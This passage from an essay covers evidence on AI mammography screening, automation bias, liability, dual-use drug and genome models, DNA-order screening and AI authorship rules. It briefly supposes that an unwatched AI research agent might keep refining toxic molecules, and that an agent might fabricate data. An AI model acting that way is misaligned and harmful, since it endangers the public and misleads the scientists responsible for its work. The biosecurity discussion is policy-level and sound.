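Other studies have found smaller benefits. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies covering about a million screenings and found almost identical detection with and without AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in Germany using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.7, but the comparison was not randomised. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, point out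 that the larger and more precise gains come from studies without randomisation, as one would expect if the groups differed in other ways. MASAI's result may depend as much on how the Swedish team combined people with software as on the software itself.

A British study shows how much the combination of human and AI readers matters. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took old mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with Google's software. Some of Warren's co-authors worked for Google. When a centre's rules required arbitration, two readers settled the case. The researchers knew which of the 45,602 women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

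Before arbitration, the first reader and the software together had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors originally found only later, between screenings or at the next round. Two human readers had flagged about one in seven. After arbitration, the shares fell to about 8% for the reader with software and 6% for the two human readers. The arbitrators had overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and most of the software's advantage disappeared.

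The arbitrators had some grounds for their decisions. Arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms, or about 33 for each cancer it wrongly dismissed. Warren and colleagues also compared the software's marks with the true position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those 84, the software had marked only places where there was no cancer. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot in one of these cases was right about that spot, although the woman had cancer elsewhere.

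A doctor can check software that detects only what she can see, but it mostly saves her time. When software detects more than that, some of its correct alarms will look like mistakes to her, and a doctor who uses her judgement will dismiss them. Warren and colleagues hope for better explanations of the software's results. These would help when a sign is visible but easy to overlook, but much less when nobody has learned to see it, as with a patient's race in an X-ray.

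### Where to set the alarm

Software that scores mammograms needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained in 1953 why such a choice cannot depend on evidence alone. As Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor recount in *Responsible AI for Research*, he argued that scientists are rarely certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. To use Rudner's comparison, a sensible inspector demands far stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

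In this example, 100,000 women are screened, 800 of whom have a cancer that screening could find. For simplicity, every alarm leads to a recall. The middle row below uses the average performance of AI on its own in the studies that Ciurescu and colleagues combined, where it caught 73.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.4% of healthy women. The other rows use invented but plausible figures, with AI catching 60% of cancers and clearing 97% of healthy women in one, and catching 85% of cancers and clearing 85% of healthy women in the other.

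| Threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Needless recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 480 | 320 | 2,976 |
| Middle | 586 | 214 | 7,539 |
| Low | 680 | 120 | 14,880 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 106 more cancers but causes 4,563 more needless recalls, or 43 for each extra cancer. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 94, with 78 more needless recalls for each. Someone who thinks missing a cancer is as bad as 50 needless recalls should choose the middle threshold, while someone who thinks it is as bad as 100 should choose the low one, even if they agree on every fact about the software. A needless recall means days of fear and sometimes a needle in the breast, and no one learns from medical training how many needless recalls are as bad as one late diagnosis.

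Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the doctor's decision before the doctor sees a patient. The doctor can still overrule an alarm, as the Swedish radiologists often did. But if the threshold is high, the software raises no alarm for 320 women with cancer, and the doctor has to find them among the nearly 97,000 images it has cleared.

The threshold can also shift without anyone choosing to move it. Transpara was set to give about a tenth of examinations the highest score, but in MASAI only 7.2% received it, so a second radiologist read the scans of about 1,500 fewer women than intended. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system ran at 12 British sites, the new data differed from the old and the threshold needed recalibrating. A screening programme needs a named person who watches for such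 changes and can explain why the threshold is where it is.

### Reporting only probabilities

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. A scientist cannot foresee every use of a result, and no single cut-off for accepting a hypothesis could suit them all. Jeffrey's example was a vaccine that might contain live polio virus, where how cautious to be depends on whether the patients are children or monkeys.

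For mammograms, the software would report, for example, a 3% chance of cancer and leave the doctor and the woman to decide whether she should return for more tests. This is appealing because one woman may dread a biopsy while another has watched her mother die of breast cancer. It also lets the woman, who lives with the consequences, see that the decision involves a value judgement.

Mussgnug and colleagues mention the standard objection that a scientist who reports a probability could be wrong about it, and so has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. The same question then arises about that decision, and so on without end. Jeffrey could answer that a person can be 3% confident without accepting any further claim. That answer works better for a person's beliefs than for a number that a company shows on a screen, because somebody at the company had to decide that the number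 was good enough to show.

Heather Douglas made a more damaging objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed experiments in which rats ate dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists counted the tumours in slides of their livers. Other pathologists later read the same slides and got different counts. A pathologist reading a borderline slide risks either causing needless regulation by calling it a tumour or endangering public health by calling it harmless. Pathologists have to make these judgements before anyone can calculate a probability, because the calculation uses their counts.

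Screening software has the same problem. Readers working with Google's system caught 92.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found, but 49.2% when cancers that appeared over the next 39 months are also counted. Both figures describe the same decisions about the same women. Someone has to decide which cancers the software should find before anyone can measure its accuracy or train it to give a probability.

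Jeffrey's proposal also has a practical limit, because a programme that screens 100,000 women cannot discuss a probability with each of them. It will call some back and send the others a letter saying that all is well, so it needs a cut-off. The proposal could still help with the few hundred women close to the cut-off.

### Automation bias and lost skill

People who have the final say may still follow a machine against the evidence, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggestion, supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

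| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The danger is probably smaller in a clinic than in the experiment. No patient depended on the answers, and a radiologist whose software was wrong 30% of the time would soon learn to distrust it. Rare errors could be more dangerous in one respect, because she would have little reason to stay alert.

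The London arbitrators made the opposite mistake and dismissed correct alarms. This may be because they were settling disagreements, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion before committing to a judgement. The Swedish trial took the easy precaution of hiding the marks until the radiologist had finished her own reading, but she could see the overall score from the start. The increase in detection was larger in the whole trial than among its first 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to trust the software, which helps as long as the software is right.

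A doctor can overrule a machine only if she keeps the skill to do so. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in only 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. If the drop came from lost skill, they lost it within a few months.

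The study by Budzyń and colleagues is weak evidence that AI caused the decline. It compared two periods and did not randomise doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients may have differed. The doctors were also much busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations. In the 734 of these that used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3%, also below the original rate. Lost skill alone would not easily explain a fall when doctors had AI to help them, but tired doctors or healthier patients would. The study is still a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, as airlines do with pilots.

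### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act classes much diagnostic software as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the hospital to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

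Lotz and Wenzel write that the law already requires a pathologist to validate AI outputs before clinical use. Their claim goes beyond Article 14, which requires oversight in proportion to the risk but does not require a specialist to confirm each result. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Until then, hospitals must rely mainly on the existing rules for medical devices.

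Article 14 deals fairly well with errors that an alert person could catch. But telling a radiologist about automation bias doesn't make her immune to it, and no amount of training will let her recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. The Act's separate requirements on data and accuracy matter more for errors she can't see, because they apply to the developer, who can count errors across thousands of patients.

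### Who pays when the doctor follows or overrides

Courts usually ask whether a doctor acted as a competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this standard to medical AI under American law in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). If software clears a mammogram with an obvious lump and the radiologist agrees, she is probably liable, since a competent colleague would have recalled the patient. If the software flags a mammogram that looks normal and she overrides it, she is probably not liable, even if cancer appears a year later. They feared that this would lead doctors to use AI only to confirm what they were going to do anyway, which would waste its ability to detect what doctors cannot see.

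Juries may judge differently. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave mock jurors the case of a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. About half held him liable if AI had missed it too, but nearly three-quarters did if AI had flagged it. A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a strong reason to recall every woman the software flags. The Swedish radiologists overruled about 400 of the most serious alarms, which helped limit needless recalls, but if any of those women turned out to have cancer, the record would show that a radiologist had dismissed the alarm.

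Patients can also sue the manufacturer. A revised EU directive, covering products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient has to prove that the software was defective and harmed her, but not that the company was careless. It is hard to prove a defect in a system that everyone expects to miss some cancers. If the system catches 73% of them, as the manufacturer said it would, a woman whose cancer it missed may have no claim. The manufacturer will also blame the hospital if the hospital had raised the threshold.

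If the software missed a woman's cancer because of a pattern linked to race, her case would be even harder to prove. Her doctor could not have seen the pattern, so she would need to show that the software failed more often for women of her race than for other women. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, but a company cannot disclose error rates by race if nobody recorded the patients' race.

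## Biological findings that could do harm

In some parts of chemistry and biology, searching for a finding can itself do harm, because a list of new poisons is dangerous if the wrong person reads it. Dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, therefore raises the question of whether to seek a finding at all. That question hardly came up with crystals or mammograms.

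### A drug company tests its own software

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported that software for discovering drugs could also propose toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. The organisers of a conference in Spiez, Switzerland, had asked the company to speak about how people might misuse such software. The conference series examines whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, as *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains. The company's scientists had never thought about misuse before the invitation, although they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

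Urbina and Ekins ran the software, though they could have given the talk without doing so. It proposed tens of thousands of molecules and predicted that some of the new ones would be more toxic than existing weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that this made them uncomfortable. They wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules. Nobody made any of them, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

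Researchers who get a surprising prediction normally have a duty to check it, and the A-Lab team was criticised for checking badly. Here a proper check would have meant making poisons, so the four researchers stopped and published a claim they had deliberately left untested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* accurately describes their result, which showed how easily someone could redirect the software. They did not show that any particular molecule was toxic.

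Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without better evidence. She is right that the study does not settle how large the practical threat is. But the company could have settled it only by doing what it was warning against, so anyone who regulates such software will have to act on weaker evidence than usual. How much weaker depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk.

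The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought the researchers were right to stop. Once they could show a potential threat, he said, they were obliged not to push it further. His argument supports their decision to stop more than their decision to start. The best defence of starting is that the work got people's attention. Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, list a White House meeting, a phone call from the FBI and several invitations from arms-control bodies. A talk about a hypothetical danger would probably have attracted less attention. Ekins still seems unsure, because in the same slides he asks whether the work should have been published and tells other scientists to ask before they begin, "Should the work even be done?"

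Before the four submitted their text, the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's federal institute for protection against such weapons, reviewed and approved it. They left out details of the method but showed them to the journal's reviewers, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. The process took five months. According to Ekins, the article then came out by accident before anyone had told the authors.

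These precautions applied to the article's text, but the list of molecules already existed by then. Invernizzi worked at the Spiez laboratory, so its review was not wholly independent, although he contributed to the article in a personal capacity. The authors pointed out that scientists in their field get no training about misuse and that machine-learning research does not require them to consider it.

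Two people saw the results, felt uneasy and stopped. If nobody had been watching, an AI research agent with a broad goal might have gone on to rank the candidates and look for ways to improve them. Resnik and colleagues list immoral research first among the ethical problems they expect from more autonomous AI. Ross King, who helped build the first robot scientist, warns in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that such systems could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". People therefore have to set an agent's stopping points before it starts, because they may not be present when the results become alarming.

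### What genome modellers left out

In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, openly released an AI model called Evo 2, along with its code and training data. The model learned from the DNA of more than 100,000 species and can write new DNA in roughly the way a language model writes text. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all* (2025) says that the developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

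Once people have downloaded a model, its developers cannot take it back or see how it is used, so they have to build in any limits before releasing it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change its mind later.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that leaving data out of Evo 2's training made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. This affects all users equally, including vaccine researchers who want to know which mutations in a flu virus matter. The limit also applies only to the version that the developers release, since other people can train an open model further.

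Other developers have set different limits. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model of viral proteins, notes that one rival's website blocks predictions for certain viral proteins and that another rival filtered viruses out of its training data. Its own developers kept their viral data after judging the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses infect humans. They may well be right, but that figure describes the training data and is little guide to how much harm the worst use of the model could do. As in nearly all these cases, the people who judged the risk also wanted the model to work well.

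Later in 2025, a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute released a preprint about using Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete phage genomes. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) is the final version. The team assembled 285 designs, of which 16 worked, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural phage, which could matter for patients whose infections no longer respond to antibiotics.

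King and colleagues set their limits before doing the experiments. They chose a harmless strain of *E. coli* as the host and a phage that biologists have studied for decades as the template. They worked at the biosafety level appropriate for phages, with some extra precautions. They also advise teams doing similar work to consult safety and security professionals throughout a project, which is clearly better than asking for advice once the results are in.

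In a commentary that Science published alongside the phage team's study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security stressed that no rules yet guarantee the safe handling of viruses designed by AI, as Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* (2026) reports. The team's restraint makes its own experiments fairly safe, but other teams are free to choose differently.

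In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, engineers who work on vaccines and public health security favour continuing the research. They point out that before a sequence on a computer can become a threat, someone has to turn it into physical DNA, assemble it and test it, and somebody else has a chance to refuse at each step.

### Access by application

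The supplier may be the most important of these people. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences before shipping it. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, from Microsoft and several other organisations, published a study of this screening in Science. They found that the software missed some potentially harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, but caught most of them after it was updated. They had worked privately with suppliers on the updates before publishing anything.

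Scientists usually have to share the data and code behind a paper so that others can check it. In this case, releasing everything might have helped someone evade the screening, so the team gave the sensitive parts to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Science accepted this in place of full release.

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explained the arrangement on the company's research blog. The material is divided into tiers by hazard level. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists with a relevant purpose. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk has fallen, and another organisation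 will take over if IBBIS closes.

In his account, Horvitz doesn't say who reviews a refusal. Suppose a doctoral student at a small university in Ghana wants to check the software that her local DNA supplier uses. She has published nothing on biosecurity, and nobody on the committee knows her supervisor. If the committee refuses her, she can't show that it was wrong, because she can't see the material. A well-known professor in Boston with the same plan would probably be given access. One independent reviewer with permission to see both the application and the material could fix this with little extra work.

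The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, recommends stricter access controls for riskier tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. It also asks those who run such schemes to balance security against fair access.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose checks on users modelled on the rules that banks follow against money laundering. They argue that filters on a model's output will miss new threats because nobody can yet predict reliably what a new protein will do. However, a bank can watch the money move after it opens an account, while someone who hands over a data file usually can't see what happens to it. A good post at a good university is also only modest evidence of good intentions.

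AI companies have begun to run such checks themselves. NTI's *Risky Business* mentions the trusted-user programmes that OpenAI runs for its biology model GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic runs for Claude Science. But companies have incentives that have little to do with the risk a particular applicant poses. Selling access gives them a reason to approve applicants, and after a bad incident they will have a reason to refuse anyone without a famous employer.

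### Whether only the user is to blame

All these arrangements assume that scientists have some responsibility for what other people do with their work. Many scientists have denied this, arguing that knowledge is neutral. Knowing which molecules are poisonous can help a drug company avoid them or a poisoner choose them. In their view, the poisoner alone is to blame because he decided to use the knowledge to do harm.

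In much basic science, researchers are not to blame when others use their discoveries to do harm. It would be unreasonable to blame the nineteenth-century chemists who worked out the structure of molecules for the gas attacks of the First World War. If scientists had to answer for every crime that used their discoveries, they could publish very little.

But the argument assumes that one person's free choice cancels everybody else's responsibility, which we reject elsewhere. If a pharmacist goes home leaving the morphine cabinet unlocked and the back door open, the thief is to blame for any theft. The pharmacist is also to blame, to a lesser degree, because she should have foreseen that a theft might happen, even though she didn't want it to.

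In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), Heather Douglas applied the everyday standards of recklessness and negligence to research. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Douglas saw no good reason to exempt scientists. They may still take a foreseeable risk if the likely benefits justify it, but they have to weigh the two.

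Scientists could also ask someone else to weigh the possible harm. Douglas replies that this person would need the power to stop or redirect their research, so scientists would give up some of their freedom along with the burden. She expects most of them would prefer to keep both. This is awkward for anyone who says that scientists should make the decisions about their findings while only users answer for the harm.

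The hard part is deciding what counts as foreseeable. When James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, he could not have known that it would lead to a bomb. By early 1939, after other scientists had split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard clearly saw the possibility and was asking colleagues to stop publishing.

The drug designers of 2020 fall in between. They were probably not negligent if negligence means missing what one's peers would have noticed, because hardly anyone in their field thought about misuse. But that standard seems too lenient, since a profession could keep it low for decades by never discussing the subject. The conference organisers in Switzerland, who were not drug designers, had seen the risk well enough to send an invitation, so the standard should include what informed outsiders can see. Since 2022, a drug designer can no longer easily say that nobody warned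 her. That warning increased the developers' share of the blame, however one divides it between developers and users.

### Openness and the public's risk

One argument for openness is that it lets outsiders find mistakes. Outside chemists could challenge the A-Lab's claims because the team had published its measurements. Similarly, a DNA supplier can't fix a flaw in its screening software until it knows about the flaw. Secrecy can also protect poor work, because it is hard to check a claim that something is too dangerous to publish.

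Unlike the Yang–Mills proof, a finding about a new poison or a flaw in screening could hurt people. Researchers cannot take back such a finding once it is public, but if they withhold it, they can still publish it next year. That is a reason to wait when in doubt, provided that someone uses the time.

One team's silence may achieve little, however. Szilard persuaded several physicists to keep quiet in 1939, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results on chain reactions that spring. If 20 teams independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 95% chance of correctly deciding to withhold it, the chance that all 20 do so is only about 36% (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so publication is more likely than not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious team decides for everyone. If a scientist knows that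 others have the same result and have withheld it, she should take their silence as evidence that she has overlooked something.

The calculation supports giving the decision to one body. It also suggests that secrecy mainly provides time to act before others make the same discovery. The Microsoft team used that time to get the screening software updated, which was much better than hoping nobody else would notice the flaw.

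The strongest reason to make that body public is that the public bears the risk. Unlike patients in a drug trial, people who might fall ill because of a published method have not consented to the risk, and they will get none of the credit for the paper. Researchers and companies gain from going ahead, so they are badly placed to judge whether a small chance of great harm to strangers is worth it. A government may also have intelligence that journal editors lack about who is trying to make weapons.

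Public bodies can also misjudge such findings, or at least change their minds. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on how bird flu might spread among mammals. It reversed its advice three months later, after seeing revised versions and hearing more about the benefits, and both papers appeared in full. Critics saw this as muddled. But the board was arguably doing its job, since it gave its reasons in public and responded to new arguments, though its members were divided over one of the papers.

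The board's main problem was that it saw the experiments only after the scientists had finished them. Similarly, the drug company had its list of molecules before anyone at Spiez read the article. A public body does most good when it decides before the work begins, and it should probably review only work whose worst outcome would affect people far outside the laboratory. If it tried to review every search of a protein database, it would have to approve most of them without reading them.

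### Rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain

Most countries have agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons, and national laws make it a crime to develop them. There is much less law on well-intentioned research that produces a dangerous result. The table lists rules from 2025 or earlier.

| | Required by law | Condition of funding, or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Laboratories must register before they hold listed pathogens and toxins | Federal funders require review of certain risky experiments; suppliers screen DNA orders voluntarily |
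| European Union | Laboratories must assess and contain work with genetically modified microbes; exporters need a licence for listed pathogens and related technology | Applicants for EU research grants must consider misuse; suppliers screen DNA orders voluntarily |
| United Kingdom | Laboratories must tell the Home Office if they hold listed pathogens and toxins, and must contain work with modified organisms | Major funders ask applicants to consider misuse; government guidance on screening DNA orders is voluntary |

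American policy has been the least settled. A federal policy published in 2024 requires federally funded institutions to identify risky experiments with certain pathogens and toxins, and to agree with the funder on how to reduce the danger. It took effect on 6 May 2025. In an executive order signed the day before, President Trump told officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. He also gave them 90 days to revise a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Officials missed both deadlines.

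Screening was apparently still voluntary in August 2026, when Inglesby and Hanke were calling for the law to require it, according to Xinhua. Many large suppliers screen anyway, but competitors can charge less by avoiding the cost, which is the usual reason for making a precaution compulsory. The same month, Pappas (2026) reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research was outpacing regulation.

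In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. The EU's AI Act is no substitute, because it exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

European export law can apply to a scientific manuscript. In 2012 the Dutch government insisted that the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent one of the two bird flu papers to Science. He obtained the licence but challenged the requirement in court. The law exempts basic scientific research, and the two sides disagreed about whether his work qualified. A court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

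Britain issued its screening guidance in October 2024, with no penalty for ignoring it. The government asked suppliers to check both the sequence and the customer, and scientists to buy from suppliers that do.

In all three places, the binding rules mostly apply to physical things, such as a vial in a freezer or a parcel crossing a border. The rules for work done on a computer are much lighter. The American policy of 2024 only encourages institutions to oversee such work, and it covers biological agents and toxins, not chemistry in general. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that chemistry has attracted far less concern than biology, despite long-standing restrictions on making or possessing certain compounds. A company that wanted to repeat the 2022 test for a conference today would probably still not need anyone's permission.

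## Journal rules on who answers for a paper

Journals have little say in what an AI agent does on a company's servers, but they decide whose names may appear on a paper. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), states that authorship confers credit and implies responsibility for the published work. Journals could treat credit and responsibility as one thing while the people who did the research could also answer for it. That changed in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts without a person's name on them.

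### The four criteria

Medical journals in many countries use ICMJE's criteria for authorship. As University of Benghazi's *ICMJE Authorship Criteria* lists them, an author must do all of the following:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
2. draft the paper or revise it critically for important intellectual content
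3. approve the final version
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The first two criteria exclude people who did too little, and the last two exclude AI. Pakistan Armed Forces Medical Journal's *Authorship Criteria* gives examples of help that isn't enough on its own to make someone an author, such as raising money, supervising a research group in general or correcting the language.

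Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a few papers named it as an author, so journals had to decide who could answer for a paper. Stokel-Walker, in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, quoted a research-integrity manager who thought such a tool might make a significant scholarly contribution but could not agree to be an author or take responsibility for a study. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. ICMJE says AI cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, the publisher Longwoods' adaptation of ICMJE's text. Authors must also describe how they used AI in both the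 cover letter and the paper. In January 2026 ICMJE added a section on the use of AI by authors, editors and reviewers, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026).

COPE's legal points are the weaker part of its case against AI authorship. A parliament could change the law to let AI systems own copyright, but a reader who suspected that a paper's data were wrong still could not hold an AI author to account.

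### Why an AI agent cannot be an author

In October 2026, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock asked whether the ban still makes sense now that AI research agents can do most of a project.

1. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for a paper and consent to its publication.
2. Only a moral agent can do either.
3. Nobody has shown that today's AI agents are moral agents.
4. So today's AI agents should not be authors, however much of the work they did.

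Step 3 depends on Resnik and colleagues' demanding standard for moral agency, which requires understanding one's duties and being motivated to fulfil them. They look for properties such as a body, consciousness, a personal history and a capacity for guilt. But a journal can reach the conclusion without deciding what a machine understands. Sentient Syllabus' *Silicone Coauthors* separates two meanings of accountability: being able to explain and defend a paper, and accepting the consequences if something goes wrong. A chatbot can attempt the first, but the second would mean nothing for it even if it understood duty perfectly, because it has no job, grant or career to lose.

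The philosopher Neil Levy rejects step 1, arguing that authorship does not require responsibility. Resnik and colleagues reply that somebody must answer when nobody can reproduce the data or an image looks faked, especially if patients could be harmed. This shows that every paper needs a responsible person, but not that this person has to be the author. In 1997 the medical editor Drummond Rennie and two colleagues proposed replacing authors with contributors, who say what they did, and guarantors, who answer for the whole paper. A journal using this scheme could list an AI agent as a contributor without implying that anyone could blame it.

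The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that because nobody can reliably tell AI text from human text, journals should ask who answers for a paper rather than who wrote it. Resnik and colleagues point out that editors could never reliably detect human ghostwriters either, but ghostwriting was still wrong. They also argue that AI agents shouldn't be treated as moral agents now just because they might become them one day, in the same way that an eight-year-old can't vote now despite probably being an adult in ten years.

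They also deny that legal personhood would be enough to make an AI agent an author, since the law can permit what is wrong. A company is a legal person, but it has no body, consciousness or capacity for guilt. By this test, neither OpenAI nor its model can be an author, although the people who work there can.

### What human authors owe

Resnik and colleagues give scientists who use AI agents three duties, the first of which is oversight. A scientist should treat the agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism, and should stay involved at every stage. They accept that this is slower but think rigour is worth the time.

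The second is disclosure of any substantial and deliberate use, such as analysing data or generating text. The paper should say what the agent did and give its name, version and training data. Most scientists could not give the training data, because they use commercial models whose makers don't publish it.

The third duty, accountability, begins after publication. The authors have to answer questions, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct. Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent an identifier, like researchers' ORCID numbers. If one version of an agent turned out to misread tables, editors could find the papers that relied on it.

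They admit that the third duty may look drastic, because universities do not usually hold a professor fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. They answer that if an agent fabricates data and the scientist isn't responsible, nobody is, which is the responsibility gap again. That is a good reason to make her accountable but a much weaker reason to blame her. If she supervised the agent carefully and still missed the fabrication, she should have to correct the paper, but she isn't guilty just because nobody else can be blamed.

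Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, would go further and forbid scientists to delegate certain parts of their work to AI, including the original research question and the final conclusions. In their view, human control must mean more than approving work that a machine has largely directed. But their list is hard to apply, because they allow AI to help with "hypothesis generation" and with finding gaps in the literature, yet forbid "idea generation" and "seeding research questions". A chemist who asks a model what nobody has yet tried with a certain catalyst is arguably using it for both the allowed and the forbidden tasks.

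### When nobody qualifies

Brian Earp, a bioethicist at the National University of Singapore, and two colleagues have raised a harder problem. Suppose an AI agent does almost all the work on a paper, and the scientist only reads the draft and suggests small changes. She has contributed too little to be an author, and the agent cannot take responsibility, so the paper has no eligible author.

Resnik and colleagues recommend involving people early, which would prevent such cases. If it is too late for that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. This advice is sensible for a scientist planning a project, but it doesn't cover a finished proof that may be correct and useful and that nobody contributed much to.

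When OpenAI published its ten mathematical results in August 2026, it wrote that putting a person's name to a proof that came entirely from an AI system "would misrepresent" both what the system had done and what genuine human intellectual work is. The company still took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, and a spokesperson told Scientific American that it was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians".

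According to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper summarising an article in Science, the company listed AI as the sole author on the October manuscripts and claimed no academic credit. ICMJE's criteria do not bind mathematicians, but they require human authors who are accountable for the work, and these manuscripts list none.

| Criterion | The model | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution | Yes | Doubtful for most of the manuscripts |
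| Drafting or critical revision | Yes | Apparently little |
| Final approval | No | Yes |
| Accountability | No | Only if particular people agree to it |

OpenAI was right that a false byline would deceive readers about who had the ideas. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions several mathematicians who had not signed the Leiden Declaration because they would sometimes name an AI system as the author of a valid proof. The same blog defends the declaration's insistence on human authors as a political position, which doesn't have to follow from an abstract definition of an author. This seems the better defence, because mathematicians can reasonably decide what purpose authorship should serve.

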